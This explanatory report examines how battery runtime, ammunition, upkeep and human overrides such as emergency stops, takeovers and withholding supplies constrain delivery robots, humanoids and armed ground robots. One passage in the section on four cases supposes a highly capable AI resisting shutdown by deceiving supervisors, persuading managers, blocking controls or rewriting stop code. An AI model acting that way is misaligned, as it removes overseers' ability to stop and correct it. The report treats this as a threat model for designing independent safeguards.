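# How physical limits and human override constrain autonomous robots and vehicles

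## What does an autonomous machine depend on, and how can a person intervene?

An autonomous machine is a robot, vehicle or weapon that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. Examples include delivery robots, driverless taxis, robot vacuum cleaners and some armed drones. All of them run on a limited supply of energy and wear out, and the armed ones also run out of ammunition. Most let a person stop them or take the controls. Engineers call any human action that takes precedence over the software's choice an override.

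How much an override or a shortage constrains the machine depends largely on whether the stop or limit relies on the software it has to overrule. A red button that breaks the circuit between battery and motors works even after the software has crashed, whereas a "stop" icon in a phone app may only send a request to that software.

### From sensor to wheel

*From Concept to Reality* (Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues, 2023) describes Laura, a prototype delivery robot that carries one standard plastic crate at up to 6 km/h. The team built it at Hamburg University of Technology and obtained permits for it to drive on pavements in Lauenburg, Germany.

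The robot senses its surroundings with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and four depth cameras pointed at the ground around it. Wheel encoders, which count rotations, and inertial sensors help the software track the robot's position on a stored map. The data go to three networked computers. An industrial PC handles the lidar and depth cameras and runs the overall process, a graphics unit handles two more cameras, and a small PC inside the purchased base manages the motors. One planning program finds a route across the map, and another repeatedly selects a speed and turning rate that keep the robot clear of obstacles.

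Those two numbers go to the motor controller, the electronics that turn a commanded speed into electric current. The current drives one motor on each side of the robot, which steers by running the two motors at different speeds. Motors, brakes and hydraulic cylinders are all actuators, the parts of a machine that turn energy into motion.

Laura's only energy source is a 480 watt-hour battery, which could supply a steady 48 watts for ten hours. It powers the computers, sensors and motors. Laura cannot drive while charging, so somebody has to take it out of service and plug it in. Repairs also need a person, and the builders found that sealing the electronics against rain, radio interference and strangers made them harder for staff to reach. A delivery robot needs no other supplies, but an armed robot also needs a person or another machine to refill its magazine.

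People type destinations into a touch screen on top of the robot, Laura, and can steer it with a modified PlayStation controller. The robot has an emergency stop button, and the person who walks with it carries another. This person must be a trained staff member with a driving licence, because the permits require constant supervision by such staff.

### Linkages, wires and safe failure

Laura has no mechanical linkage, which is a physical connection, such as a shaft, cable or hydraulic line, that carries a person's force from a control to the part it moves. In an ordinary car, the driver turns the steering column, which moves the steering rack and turns the front wheels. This works even with every computer in the car switched off, though the driver has to pull harder.

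By-wire control replaces the shaft with an electrical signal from the wheel, pedal or stick to a computer, which moves the actuator. Laura's joystick works this way, and so does steer-by-wire in a car, where electronics alone calculate and set the angle of the front wheels.

By-wire control makes it important to know what happens when a part breaks. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that engineers used the terms for this inconsistently, and proposed stricter definitions. After a given fault, a system is fail-operational if it keeps working with at least its normal performance, fail-degraded if it still does its job safely but below normal performance, and fail-safe if it stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk.

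Laura's brakes are fail-safe. Brakes of this type typically have a spring that clamps them shut and a current that holds them open, so a dead battery stops the robot. Stolte and colleagues illustrate the other terms with a steer-by-wire car in which two motors, A and B, push the same steering rack, so that the total turning force is

τ = τ_A + τ_B.

Suppose motor A fails and goes slack. If motor B can supply all the force the car requires, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to steer safely, the steering is fail-degraded. Motor A alone is fail-safe, because it went slack instead of jamming the rack. The label always depends on the particular combination of faults, since the same car would be out of control if both motors went slack at speed.

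Designers want fail-operational parts, which keep working after a fault, wherever stopping is dangerous. Cutting all power works well for halting a delivery robot but is dangerous for a drone in flight or a car in a bend. Drones and cars therefore need a working part to carry out the stop, which makes it harder to keep the stop independent of the software.

A driverless car's automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. The vehicle should reach a minimal risk condition when a trip "cannot or should not be continued" (SAE J3016, an industry standard, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, 2022). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines this condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. How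 the vehicle stops depends on the place and the fault. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault that pulls onto the hard shoulder of a motorway, brakes gently and switches on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar might instead halt on the spot.

Stolte and colleagues point out that a vehicle stopped in a "minimal risk condition" (MRC) may still pose more risk than society accepts, for instance if it stands in a live lane. The same concern came up during work on the first international regulation for driverless systems, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafting papers expand MRC as "mitigated risk condition". SAE's *ADS*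 (2026), a proposal on the reporting rules, notes that the text did not require a report when a vehicle reached that condition in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place.

### Stopping, taking over and withholding

A person who wants to intervene can stop the machine, take it over, or withhold what it needs.

Stopping asks least of the person. Each of Laura's two emergency stop buttons cuts the power to the motors and engages the mechanical brakes. The builders set the braking at 3.5 metres per second squared, the minimum that German traffic law demands, which brings the robot from 6 km/h to rest in about 40 centimetres. A stop of this kind need not turn the machine off. *Development of a ROS-based Architecture* (2023) describes a delivery robot with one switch for the whole robot and another for its motors alone, so that a person can halt it while its computers keep running.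 In everyday speech both would be a "kill switch", a name that also covers commands to shut down a whole fleet or an AI system in a data centre. (Safety standards sort stops by whether power goes at once or only after a controlled halt.)

In a takeover, a person assumes control and keeps operating the machine. Laura's supervisor does this by holding down a dead man's switch, a button on the wireless controller that puts the robot in manual mode at once and makes it brake when released. Unlike a stop, a takeover lets the person move the machine out of the way. When diagnostics on the Ottobot, a commercial delivery robot, detect a fault, a remote operator can override the controls and drive it to the nearest workshop. Its makers, quoted in Uncrewed Systems Technology (2023), say this prevents a robot from stopping in the middle of a road. But a takeover requires more working parts than an emergency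 stop, which needs little more than a switch and a spring. The radio link, the motor controller and the program that reads the joystick must all function.

EU law partly separates overriding a system from stopping it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act lists the ability to override or reverse an AI system's output separately from the ability to halt the system with a stop button. The European Commission's vehicle regulation goes further and forbids remote driving. A remote operator may ask the automated driving system to begin a stopping manoeuvre, or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes, but may not take over the driving.

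Withholding means refusing the machine its next charge, load of ammunition or repair. It requires no button or signal, but it is slow because the machine can keep running until its current supply runs out. Operators already plan around this limited supply. The Ottobot's dispatch system, for example, checks each robot's battery and does not assign a long trip to a robot that could not finish it and still reach a charger. A person who controls the charger can use this dependence as an override when the machine does not need to stop urgently.

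### What must be true for an intervention to work

To intervene, a person must first notice that something is wrong. Laura's supervisor walks beside the machine and can see it drift towards the kerb. A remote supervisor sees only what the machine transmits, so how well they can override it depends on the quality of that information. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to let a supervisor receive information about it remotely, according to HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment. Withholding a charge depends less on remote information, because people can inspect a machine each evening when it comes in to charge.

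That person also needs the authority to act, and needs to know they have it. The permits settle this for Laura by requiring a trained supervisor. A passer-by who sees the robot block a wheelchair can reach the red button just as easily, but may well wonder whether they are allowed to press it. Authority over charging, ammunition and spare parts often belongs to someone else, such as a depot manager, a quartermaster or a supplier under contract.

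The person must also be able to reach the control in time. Anyone who can keep up with a robot moving at walking pace can press a button on it, but people outside a truck moving at 80 km/h cannot use a button on the truck. A worn or handheld transmitter works from farther away, but it depends on a radio link that can fail. Thiel and colleagues could not find a remote stop system certified to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, so they used one without that certification.

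Finally, the signal must work regardless of what the software does. A stop that meets this condition is an independent stop, meaning that its signal does not pass through the software it has to overrule. *WiXus* (2026) describes a research robot with wheels and legs that has such a stop. One battery powers the whole robot, but the current to the motors runs through a relay (an electrically operated switch) that a wireless emergency stop opens. The computer draws its power through a separate switch and is not part of this circuit.

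The delivery robot described in *A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) has two processors. The main computer plans the route and sends speed commands down a one-way cable to a small motor board. If no valid command arrives for 200 milliseconds, the board sets motor power to zero. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the robot travels 60 centimetres in that time. This protects against a main computer that crashes, but not against one that keeps sending wrong commands on schedule. The robot also has a web dashboard with an emergency stop, but commands from the internet pass through the main computer, so this stop relies on the part most likely to be at fault. The motor circuit also has relays, which Gamar and colleagues describe as a "software-controlled or external hardware kill switch". The two versions may use identical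 relays, but only the one with an external switch is independent of the robot's software.

A takeover of a by-wire machine can rarely meet this condition in full, because a computer must turn the joystick's position into motor current. The best a designer can do is make that computer small and separate and back it up with an independent stop. Withholding a supply meets the condition only if the machine has no other source. If a robot can drive itself onto an automatic charging dock, the person has to control the dock's power supply, but a building-management program may control it instead.

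### Four cases

How well these conditions hold depends on what has gone wrong. The easiest case is a single faulty machine, such as one with a failed sensor or a frozen program. Everyone involved wants the machine to stop, and nothing is working to keep it running. Engineers design emergency stops, timeouts and fail-safe brakes mainly for this case.

When a whole fleet has the same fault, there can be too few people to intervene. A hundred vehicles that run the same software update or depend on the same mobile network may all fail within a minute. Each has a working override button, but there are not a hundred people to press them. If one remote operator looks after 20 robots that fail together and each rescue takes three minutes, the last robot waits almost an hour.

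When hostile people seize machines through theft, hacking or inside access, it may be easy to notice and clear who has the authority to intervene, but the rightful owner can no longer reach the controls. Overrides can even help the attacker. Anyone with the password to a remote takeover channel can use it to steal a vehicle, and an attacker could use a fleet-wide stop command to halt a city's taxis. The attackers still have to find charge and parts for the machines they seize.

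The hardest case is a group of machines directed by a highly capable AI, meaning one that matches or exceeds skilled people at planning, persuasion and software work, and can direct many machines at once. Such a system might show shutdown resistance, which means acting to avoid or delay being turned off. Unlike a broken sensor, it could adapt when someone walks towards the stop button. It could also interfere with every condition for intervention at once, by sending false reports to the supervisor, talking the manager out of acting, placing machines between people and the controls, or rewriting the program that handles the stop command. If the button opens a relay that has no connection to the software, the AI cannot close that relay by rewriting code. But someone still has to reach the button, and the machine must have no human or robotic helper that can switch it back on.

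## How long can a robot run before it must be recharged?

The runtime of a battery-powered machine is the energy in its battery divided by the average power it draws:

t = E / P.

Tesla's Optimus Gen 2, a humanoid (a robot with roughly human proportions), has a 2.3 kilowatt-hour (kWh) battery that lasts for about two hours of active work, according to *Humanoid Robots Near Commercialization as Solid-State Batteries Advance* (2026), a report by the market research firm TrendForce. Its average draw is therefore about 1.15 kilowatts, similar to that of a microwave oven. Standing still takes less power, but still a significant amount. Unitree's H1 has a 0.864 kWh battery and lasts less than four hours in static operation, so it draws more than 216 watts.

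TrendForce estimates that most current humanoid robots run for two to four hours. After critics complained that the companion robot U1 would not last a night, its Chinese maker, UBTech, said in July 2026 that the same range was typical of the industry, according to TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026).

Most runtime figures come from manufacturers and depend heavily on what the robot was doing during the test. Direct measurements are harder to find. *Stay Seated* (Yanagida, Miyazawa and Horii, 2026) reports that a Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid, drew 111 watts from its battery while standing still. At that rate, its 421 watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours. This estimate is extrapolated from a single 60-second trial, and a robot that walks or lifts things would run down sooner.

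### From runtime to range

To work out how far a machine can get, engineers use its cost of transport, which is power divided by weight times speed:

CoT = P / (m g v),

where m is the mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²) and v is the speed. The units cancel. Multiplying top and bottom by the travel time gives an equivalent form, energy divided by weight times distance. A cost of transport of 1 therefore means that moving the robot one metre along a flat floor takes as much energy as lifting it one metre straight up.

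In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) for a 30.7 kg humanoid that can either walk on flat feet or turn its ankles and roll on wheels. They sent it back and forth along an eight-metre indoor track and recorded the battery's voltage and current. The cost of transport was between 1.0 and 1.7 for walking, depending on the speed setting, and between 0.32 and 0.67 for rolling with straight knees.

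Rearranging the formula gives the range:

d = E / (m g × CoT).

If this robot, which weighs 301 newtons, carried the G1's 421 watt-hour (1.52 million joule) pack, it could walk 5 km at a cost of transport of 1.0. At 1.65, the value for the fastest walking setting, it could walk 3 km. On wheels, at 0.32, it could travel almost 16 km. An electric car that weighs 1,900 kg and uses 150 watt-hours per kilometre has a cost of transport of about 0.03.

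At the fastest setting, the operators commanded 1 metre per second and the robot drew 173 watts. It used 8.1 kilojoules to cover 16 metres, which takes 47 seconds at that power, so its actual speed was about 0.34 metres per second. Calculating with the commanded speed would give a cost of transport of only 0.57 and a range nearly three times the true one.

Tests on flat indoor floors also overstate how long a robot can run on hilly ground. Ounally, Pierre and Laconte (2026), in *Energy Prediction on Sloping Ground for Quadruped Robots*, walked a four-legged Unitree B1 over a ramp and natural grass with slopes of roughly 5 to 20 degrees. Going uphill used more energy as the slope steepened. Going downhill used less, but still some, because the legs keep working and every footfall loses energy as heat and impact. Walking sideways across a slope used a lot of energy in both directions. Lifting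 the robot's weight alone adds the sine of the slope angle to the cost of transport, so a 10-degree climb adds 0.17 before any losses in the motors.

### Where the power goes

The literature review *Energy Efficiency in Robotics Software* (2025) reports that motors use the most energy in most robots, followed by computing. *ToddlerBot* (2025), a paper on a small open-source humanoid, budgets 15 watts for the computer and camera and 60 watts for the motors during continuous walking, so an hour's walk needs 75 watt-hours. In the laboratory, where the robot walks only occasionally, its battery lasts three to five hours.

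*Humanoid Factors* (2026) notes that a humanoid also uses energy to stay upright, even when idle. Wheeled robots largely avoid this. A motor holding a bent knee in place does no mechanical work, but current still flows through its windings and produces heat. Yanagida and colleagues roughly estimated this power use by seating their G1 on an office chair, which reduced its draw from 111 to 101 watts. The remaining 101 watts went to the electronics and whatever effort the seated posture still required.

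Ning and colleagues similarly found that their robot drew 74 watts standing still, although its motors delivered less than half a watt of mechanical power. They treat those 74 watts as the baseline for the computer, radios, motor electronics and other auxiliary parts. At its fastest walking setting, the robot drew 173 watts, of which about 43% was baseline and the other 99 watts went to walking. Nobody can neatly divide those 99 watts between moving forward and staying upright, since each step does both.

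Better software can considerably reduce the energy a robot spends on walking. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained a walking program for a child-sized humanoid with an explicit limit on energy use. The robot used about one-sixth as much energy as it did with a conventional controller that plans each movement from a physical model, and less than half as much as with a standard learned controller. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, reported a smaller gain. They trained a simulated G1 as if it were walking gently downhill, then removed the slope. On the real robot, combining this method with recorded human motion reduced the mechanical cost of transport by 16.3%. Without the recordings, the reduction was 4.5%, which was within the variation between trials.

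The energy limit therefore depends partly on software, which cannot add energy to a battery pack but largely determines how fast it drains. The possible savings are limited, however. Even if walking used no energy, Ning's robot would still draw its baseline power, and its runtime would only a little more than double. Saving more would require shutting down the electronics too, which a robot can do while it waits. A 421 watt-hour pack could power a one-watt sleep circuit for more than two weeks, so a two-hour runtime limits how long the robot can be active much more than it limits when.

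Computing may use a larger share of a robot's energy in future. TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026) reports that UBTech told Chinese media its newest factory humanoid, the Walker S3, has five to six times the computing capacity of its predecessor. More computing usually also produces more heat, and both the electronics and the motors have to stay within safe temperatures.

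### Why not carry more energy?

Writing the battery's energy as its mass m_b times its energy per kilogram e turns the range formula into

d = (e / g) × (m_b / m) / CoT.

Range depends on the fraction of the machine's mass that is battery, regardless of the machine's size. A typical lithium-ion pack stores around 200 watt-hours per kilogram, so the 421 watt-hour pack in the example would weigh about 2 kg, or 7% of the robot's mass. An electric car can devote a quarter of its mass to a flat battery pack under the floor, where the weight also makes the car more stable.

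A humanoid has no such floor. Its torso holds the computer and several large motors, and its limbs are full of actuators. Cells in a leg would have to swing with every step. Cells in the chest raise the centre of mass, so the hips and knees need stronger motors, which are heavier and draw more power. In 第一财经's *人形机器人现“电量焦虑” 行业正在积极探索换电等不同路线* (2026), a Chinese business news item, Xu Wei, who runs an energy subsidiary of the car-parts maker Joyson, lists cramped internal space and the sudden bursts of power needed for vigorous movement among the industry's main battery problems. These bursts make it harder to choose a cell, because cells built for high power generally store less energy per kilogram.

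Liquid fuel would solve the storage problem. Diesel holds about 12 kWh per kilogram, 60 times as much as the battery pack. A small engine turns perhaps a quarter of that energy into useful work, while an electric motor turns around 90% of the battery's energy into work. Diesel therefore still provides about 17 times as much useful work per kilogram, 3 kWh compared with 0.18 kWh. But an engine adds weight, noise, heat and exhaust. Boston Dynamics built the LS3, an engine-powered four-legged pack carrier, for the US military, which wanted it to go 24 hours without refuelling. The Marine Corps shelved it in 2015, largely because it was too loud. Exhaust alone rules out engines for most indoor robots, but engines remain common in long-range drones and military vehicles.

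Better battery cells help less. According to TrendForce, solid-state batteries, which replace the liquid inside a cell with a solid and store more energy per kilogram, have let a few humanoid robots run for more than four hours.

### Robots that refill themselves

If the pack cannot grow much, the alternative is to refill it faster. The share of the day that a robot can work is

uptime = running time / (running time + refill time).

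UBTech's Walker S2 walks to a charging station when its battery runs low, takes out the pack with its own hands and inserts a fresh one. The swap takes under three minutes, according to Price (2025), *UBTech Walker S2 Swaps Batteries Autonomously*. If each battery lasts two hours, the low end of the range UBTech gives for the industry, and each swap takes three minutes, then not counting the walk to the station, the robot would run for 120 of every 123 minutes, or about 98% of the time. It would lose roughly 35 minutes a day to battery changes.

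Agility Robotics takes a different route with Digit 5, a warehouse humanoid that charges in nine minutes and then works for 90, according to IT之家's *充电9分钟工作90分钟，人形机器人要忙起来了* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site. The previous model worked only two minutes for each minute of charging. The Robot Report gives up to four hours per charge for an earlier Digit that could already dock itself. Putting those figures together gives the following comparison, which ignores the walk to the charger:

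| Robot | Running time | Refill time | Share of the day at work | Refills per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit | up to 4 hours | about 2 hours | 67% | 4 |
| Digit 5 (design target) | 90 minutes | 9 minutes | 91% | 14 to 15 |
| Walker S2 (2 hours assumed) | 2 hours | under 3 minutes | 98% | about 12 |

Digit 5 should work longer each day than its predecessor, but it could not run for two hours without recharging. It also needs a much more powerful charger, because it takes in enough energy for 90 minutes of work in nine minutes. The charger must therefore deliver at least ten kilowatts for every kilowatt the robot draws while working. A European household socket supplies about three kilowatts.

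Manufacturers' rated run times have climbed quickly in 2026, but robots may not match them in real work. Galbot, another Chinese maker, rates its S1 at eight hours and advertises round-the-clock operation with automatic battery swaps. According to company technical documents cited in *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026), the eight-hour figure comes from laboratory tests at 60% average speed. The S1 works on production lines at the battery maker CATL, where its run time will depend on the task. UBTech also rates its Walker S3 at up to eight hours, and the robot can change one of its two batteries without shutting down. Samsung may show a humanoid in January 2027 that swaps its own two battery packs in ten minutes, according to *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries* (Shaik, 2026).

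Agility wants Digit 5 to work more than 20 hours in every 24. The table's 91% equals almost 22 hours, so the target leaves close to two hours for interruptions other than charging. In August, *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reported that customers would receive early units in December 2026. By October the company had moved the first trials to the first half of 2027, so the 20-hour day has not yet been tested in a working warehouse.

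The available field results measure total work or completed shifts, not runtime on a single charge. Agility reports 65,000 hours of operation across its Digit robots, and its customer GXO says Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at one site in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). These totals are good evidence that the robots do paid work, but both cover many charges, and the hours also cover many robots. *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026) reports that the company's humanoids sorted parts in its car factory for a full eight-hour shift. A robot can use several battery packs during a shift, so this does not establish an eight-hour runtime.

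### Machines that collect energy as they go

A few machines hardly need a charger because they draw energy from the sun or wind. The Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft from Airbus, stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022. It has a wingspan of 25 metres but weighs only about 75 kg, and by day it charges the batteries that turn its propellers at night. In 2019 a Saildrone, an uncrewed boat that uses wind to move and sunlight to run its instruments, sailed around Antarctica in 196 days.

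These machines manage it because they need very little power for their size. The same approach would not work for a humanoid that draws 1.15 kilowatts. Working 23 or so hours a day, it would use about 27 kWh, nearly as much as an average American home. A square metre of solar panel in a sunny place yields roughly 1 kWh a day, so the robot would need around 27 square metres of panel, too much to carry through a doorway. Long-endurance craft give up speed and payload to stay out for so long, and weather or worn parts eventually end the trip.

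Drones that take power from the grid avoid that trade-off. Engineers at the University of Southern Denmark built one that lands on a live overhead line, grips the cable and charges from the magnetic field around it. In outdoor tests, it flew, landed and recharged repeatedly for hours without human help. The field exists only while current flows, so the line's operator could stop the drone from charging by shutting off the current, but this would also cut power to customers.

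### Who controls the supply?

A robot that charges itself doesn't need a person to plug it in, but it still depends on the charger, the spare battery packs and the grid that supplies them. Whoever controls these can still stop the robot by withholding them, although that takes more than unplugging one cable.

Spare battery packs let robots keep working after their chargers are switched off. Suppose each robot runs for two hours per pack and has three charged spares. If someone switches off the chargers just as a robot fits a fresh pack, it can work for eight more hours on that pack and the spares. Anyone who wants the fleet to stop sooner has to lock up the spares as well. Price notes that owners can reduce downtime by keeping more batteries than robots. The extra batteries also give the factory less control over when its robots stop.

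A robot may also be able to charge elsewhere. An ordinary three-kilowatt socket would recharge a 2.3 kWh pack in about an hour, if the robot had the right lead and hands to plug it in. A small diesel generator burns about a third of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so supplying 27 kWh a day takes eight or nine litres, and a 200-litre drum would keep one humanoid running for more than three weeks. Digit 5's nine-minute charge is harder to replace because it requires unusually powerful equipment. The fastest-charging robot may therefore be easier to deprive of power, at least if its owner wants it to keep up the same pace.

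A person can control recharging without relying on software only if every charger has a hand-operated breaker upstream and the battery packs are kept in storage that the robots cannot unlock.

Battery makers also have some control over robots over a period of months, because batteries wear out. UBTech rates each Walker S3 battery for 3,000 charge cycles, according to *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026). A battery would reach that number in a little under three years at three full cycles a day, or in 250 days at 12 a day. A fleet cut off from new batteries will therefore shrink, but far too slowly for this to be a way of stopping the robots.

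Self-charging also removes the daily moment when somebody sees the robot and can decide to leave it unplugged. With automatic battery swaps, the robot keeps running unless a person deliberately interrupts it. Gonzales presents this reduced need for people as the main commercial attraction, and for a factory owner it is. But anyone who relies on the battery as a safeguard now needs somebody to stop the robot, which would otherwise have stopped when its charge ran out.

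### What a short runtime does not limit

Even an enforced two-hour limit only restricts how long a machine can act before it needs more energy. How much harm it can do in that time depends on its speed, its strength and what it can reach. A 1,900 kg car travelling at 50 km/h has about 0.05 kWh of kinetic energy, less than a thousandth of what a 75 kWh battery holds, and it could hit someone in the first minute after leaving the charger. A humanoid can open the wrong valve or start a fire in seconds, and the damage can keep spreading after its battery runs out.

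A group of robots can operate for longer than any one of its members. A hundred robots that can each run for two hours have 200 robot-hours between them, so by taking turns they can keep the group active for days. If they all run at once, they may finish their task before withholding the next charge can stop them.

Limited battery life is most useful against slow harms that require robots to stay in place, such as blocking a road or occupying a building. People can keep their distance and wait for the batteries to run out, as long as they are sure that nothing is charging the robots. They can also wait out an armed ground robot, since someone has to recharge it. Waiting is risky with humanoids, because a 43 kg machine like the Walker S2 may drop its load or fall over when its battery runs out.

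## How far do ammunition and upkeep limit an armed robot?

An armed robot runs out of ammunition as well as charge, and its gun, tracks and batteries wear out. The best-documented example so far is the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. Its turret carries a 12.7 mm Browning M2 heavy machine gun. In 2025 a unit of Ukraine's Third Army Corps used one to hold off Russian troops for 45 days with no soldiers at the position.

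An operator about 10 km away fired this robot's gun while aerial drones watched for movement, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*. The *Droid TW-12.7* product page from Spetstechnoexport, a Ukrainian arms exporter, also lists AI-assisted automatic targeting, but Ukrainian officials say that a soldier must control what such machines do. Although the case doesn't test a robot that picks its own targets, it is a useful test of supply because a machine gun uses up cartridges at the same rate whether a person or software fires it.

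### Two days between services

The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, said in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that the robot left its post every two days to meet a crew sheltering about 4 km behind the front line. The crew took about four hours to service the gun, restock the ammunition and recharge the battery. After the unit bought extra battery packs with its own money, the stop took two hours.

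The share of time on duty is calculated the same way as for a robot that recharges. Two days at the post and four hours of work give 48 / (48 + 4), or 92%. The spare packs cut the work to two hours, which gives 48 / (48 + 2), or 96%. Including the drive lowers these figures to about 90% and 94%, since 4 km takes 34 minutes each way at the robot's top speed of 7 km/h.

Those are high percentages for a vehicle with a range of 25 km, which is only three and a half hours of driving at top speed. The Droid lasted two days because it spent most of them standing still. By contrast, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, cites a Ukrainian unit that sent one Termit cargo robot on 18 trips in a month. The Termit was moving for 88.5 hours, or about 12% of the time.

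The 45 days therefore consisted of about 22 two-day stretches, and people tended the robot after each one. Nobody has reported how long it would have lasted without them. Sources disagree on other details. Washington Technology describes a single road junction and places the defence in the summer of 2025, while Business Insider says the robot moved between several positions and gives the month as December. Nearly everything known about the mission comes from the unit, which raises money from the public for its robots, and from DevDroid, which sells them.

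### Thirty-three seconds of fire

The turret holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, puts the rate of fire of the air-cooled M2 at 550 rounds a minute. With the trigger held down, the gun would be empty after

300 / 550 = 0.55 minutes, or about 33 seconds.

Continuous fire would use up 300 rounds in about 35 seconds, but gunners fire in short bursts, so the ammunition lasts longer. At six rounds a burst, 300 rounds make 50 bursts, or roughly one an hour for two days. This may be enough to keep small groups of infantry from crossing a road, but a serious assault could exhaust the supply in a few minutes. A spokesperson for the corps told Washington Technology that there was "never enough" battery charge, and that the same was true of ammunition.

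Every extra belt of ammunition shortens the robot's range, since 300 rounds of this calibre weigh roughly 40 kg with their links. Firing also wears out the gun, and long bursts at the full rate can ruin a barrel within a few thousand rounds. A robot that emptied its magazine every two days would have used up to 23 full loads (the first one and 22 refills), or 6,900 rounds, so it might have needed a new barrel before the 45 days were up.

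An armed robot can fire only the rounds it carries, whatever software it runs. But the software affects how much damage those rounds do. A targeting program that takes two shots to hit a target instead of twenty gets ten times as many hits from a 300-round belt, just as a better walking program makes a battery last longer.

DevDroid has since addressed the charging problem with a petrol or diesel generator that recharges the batteries while the robot drives or stands still. *Ukraine's DevDroid doubles operating range of its ground robots with generators* (Khrystoforov, 2026) cites the company's chief executive, Yurii Poritskyi, as saying that the generator raises the range from 20–40 km to 80–100 km, lets the robot stay in position for about a week, and costs a third as much as one battery. Poritskyi also said that a few degrees of frost can cut a battery's capacity by up to 30%, and that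 it is difficult to find a strong power supply near the front. The generator still needs fuel deliveries, but petrol is easier to bring forward than a charging station.

Over a week at the post, ammunition is the tighter limit. Spread over seven days, 300 rounds come to 43 a day, or seven short bursts. In a quiet sector the robot might well stay out all week. In heavy fighting it would have to return for ammunition before it ran out of fuel, unless somebody brought it more rounds.

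### The gun at Lohatla

The standard story of a weapon that stopped only when it was empty comes from an accident at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun, killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the next day, reported that a computer fault made the gun swing through a full circle and fire hundreds of shells while an officer tried and failed to shut it down. According to that report, the gun stopped after emptying two 250-round magazines. The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) also reported that the gun fired until it ran out of ammunition.

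The defence minister gave a quite different official account in Lekota (2007), *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets. All were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrels in place. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left, towards the other guns, and one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots. Each magazine can hold 137 rounds.

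Accounts disagree on how long the burst lasted. Lekota's written statement gives under a second, and Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quotes the minister as telling parliament one-eighth of a second. At 550 rounds a minute, the rate in the first newspaper account, 15 to 20 shots take about two seconds. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reports eight shells in two seconds. All of these official numbers fall far short of a full magazine, but the gun had already fired that morning, so its magazine may have been partly empty. Lekota's statement does not explain why the burst ended. The gun may have run out of ammunition, but only one or two news reports support that, and the version with hundreds of shells is almost certainly wrong.

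There is better evidence about the cause. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry found a mechanical failure. A connection broke between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had failed earlier on a gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The police investigation ruled out both a software fault and human negligence.

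Some people dispute the part about negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that the gun's end-stops, physical blocks that keep it from turning outside a set arc, appeared to have been missing. Young said the end-stops would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, the opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked why the fixed safety pins that limit the firing area had not held the gun. The full report could settle this, but the government had not published it when Lekota's successor took questions on the accident.

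Limited ammunition would be a poor safeguard even if the gun at Lohatla did fire until it was empty. A full magazine of 137 rounds lasts 15 seconds per barrel, and the soldiers died within about the first two seconds. If Young is right about the end-stops, a correctly placed piece of metal would have protected them regardless of the state of the gun's magazine or computer.

### Within reach of the operators

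Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reconstructs two accidents with the Patriot, an American air defence system. In one, on 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's software misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly also failed. The operator accepted the software's classification and approved the shot, which killed the jet's crew.

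After that, the Army kept its Patriots on standby. On 2 April a false track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, appeared to show an incoming ballistic missile. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare, but it was set to fire automatically, and it launched a missile that hit a US Navy F/A-18 fighter and killed the pilot.

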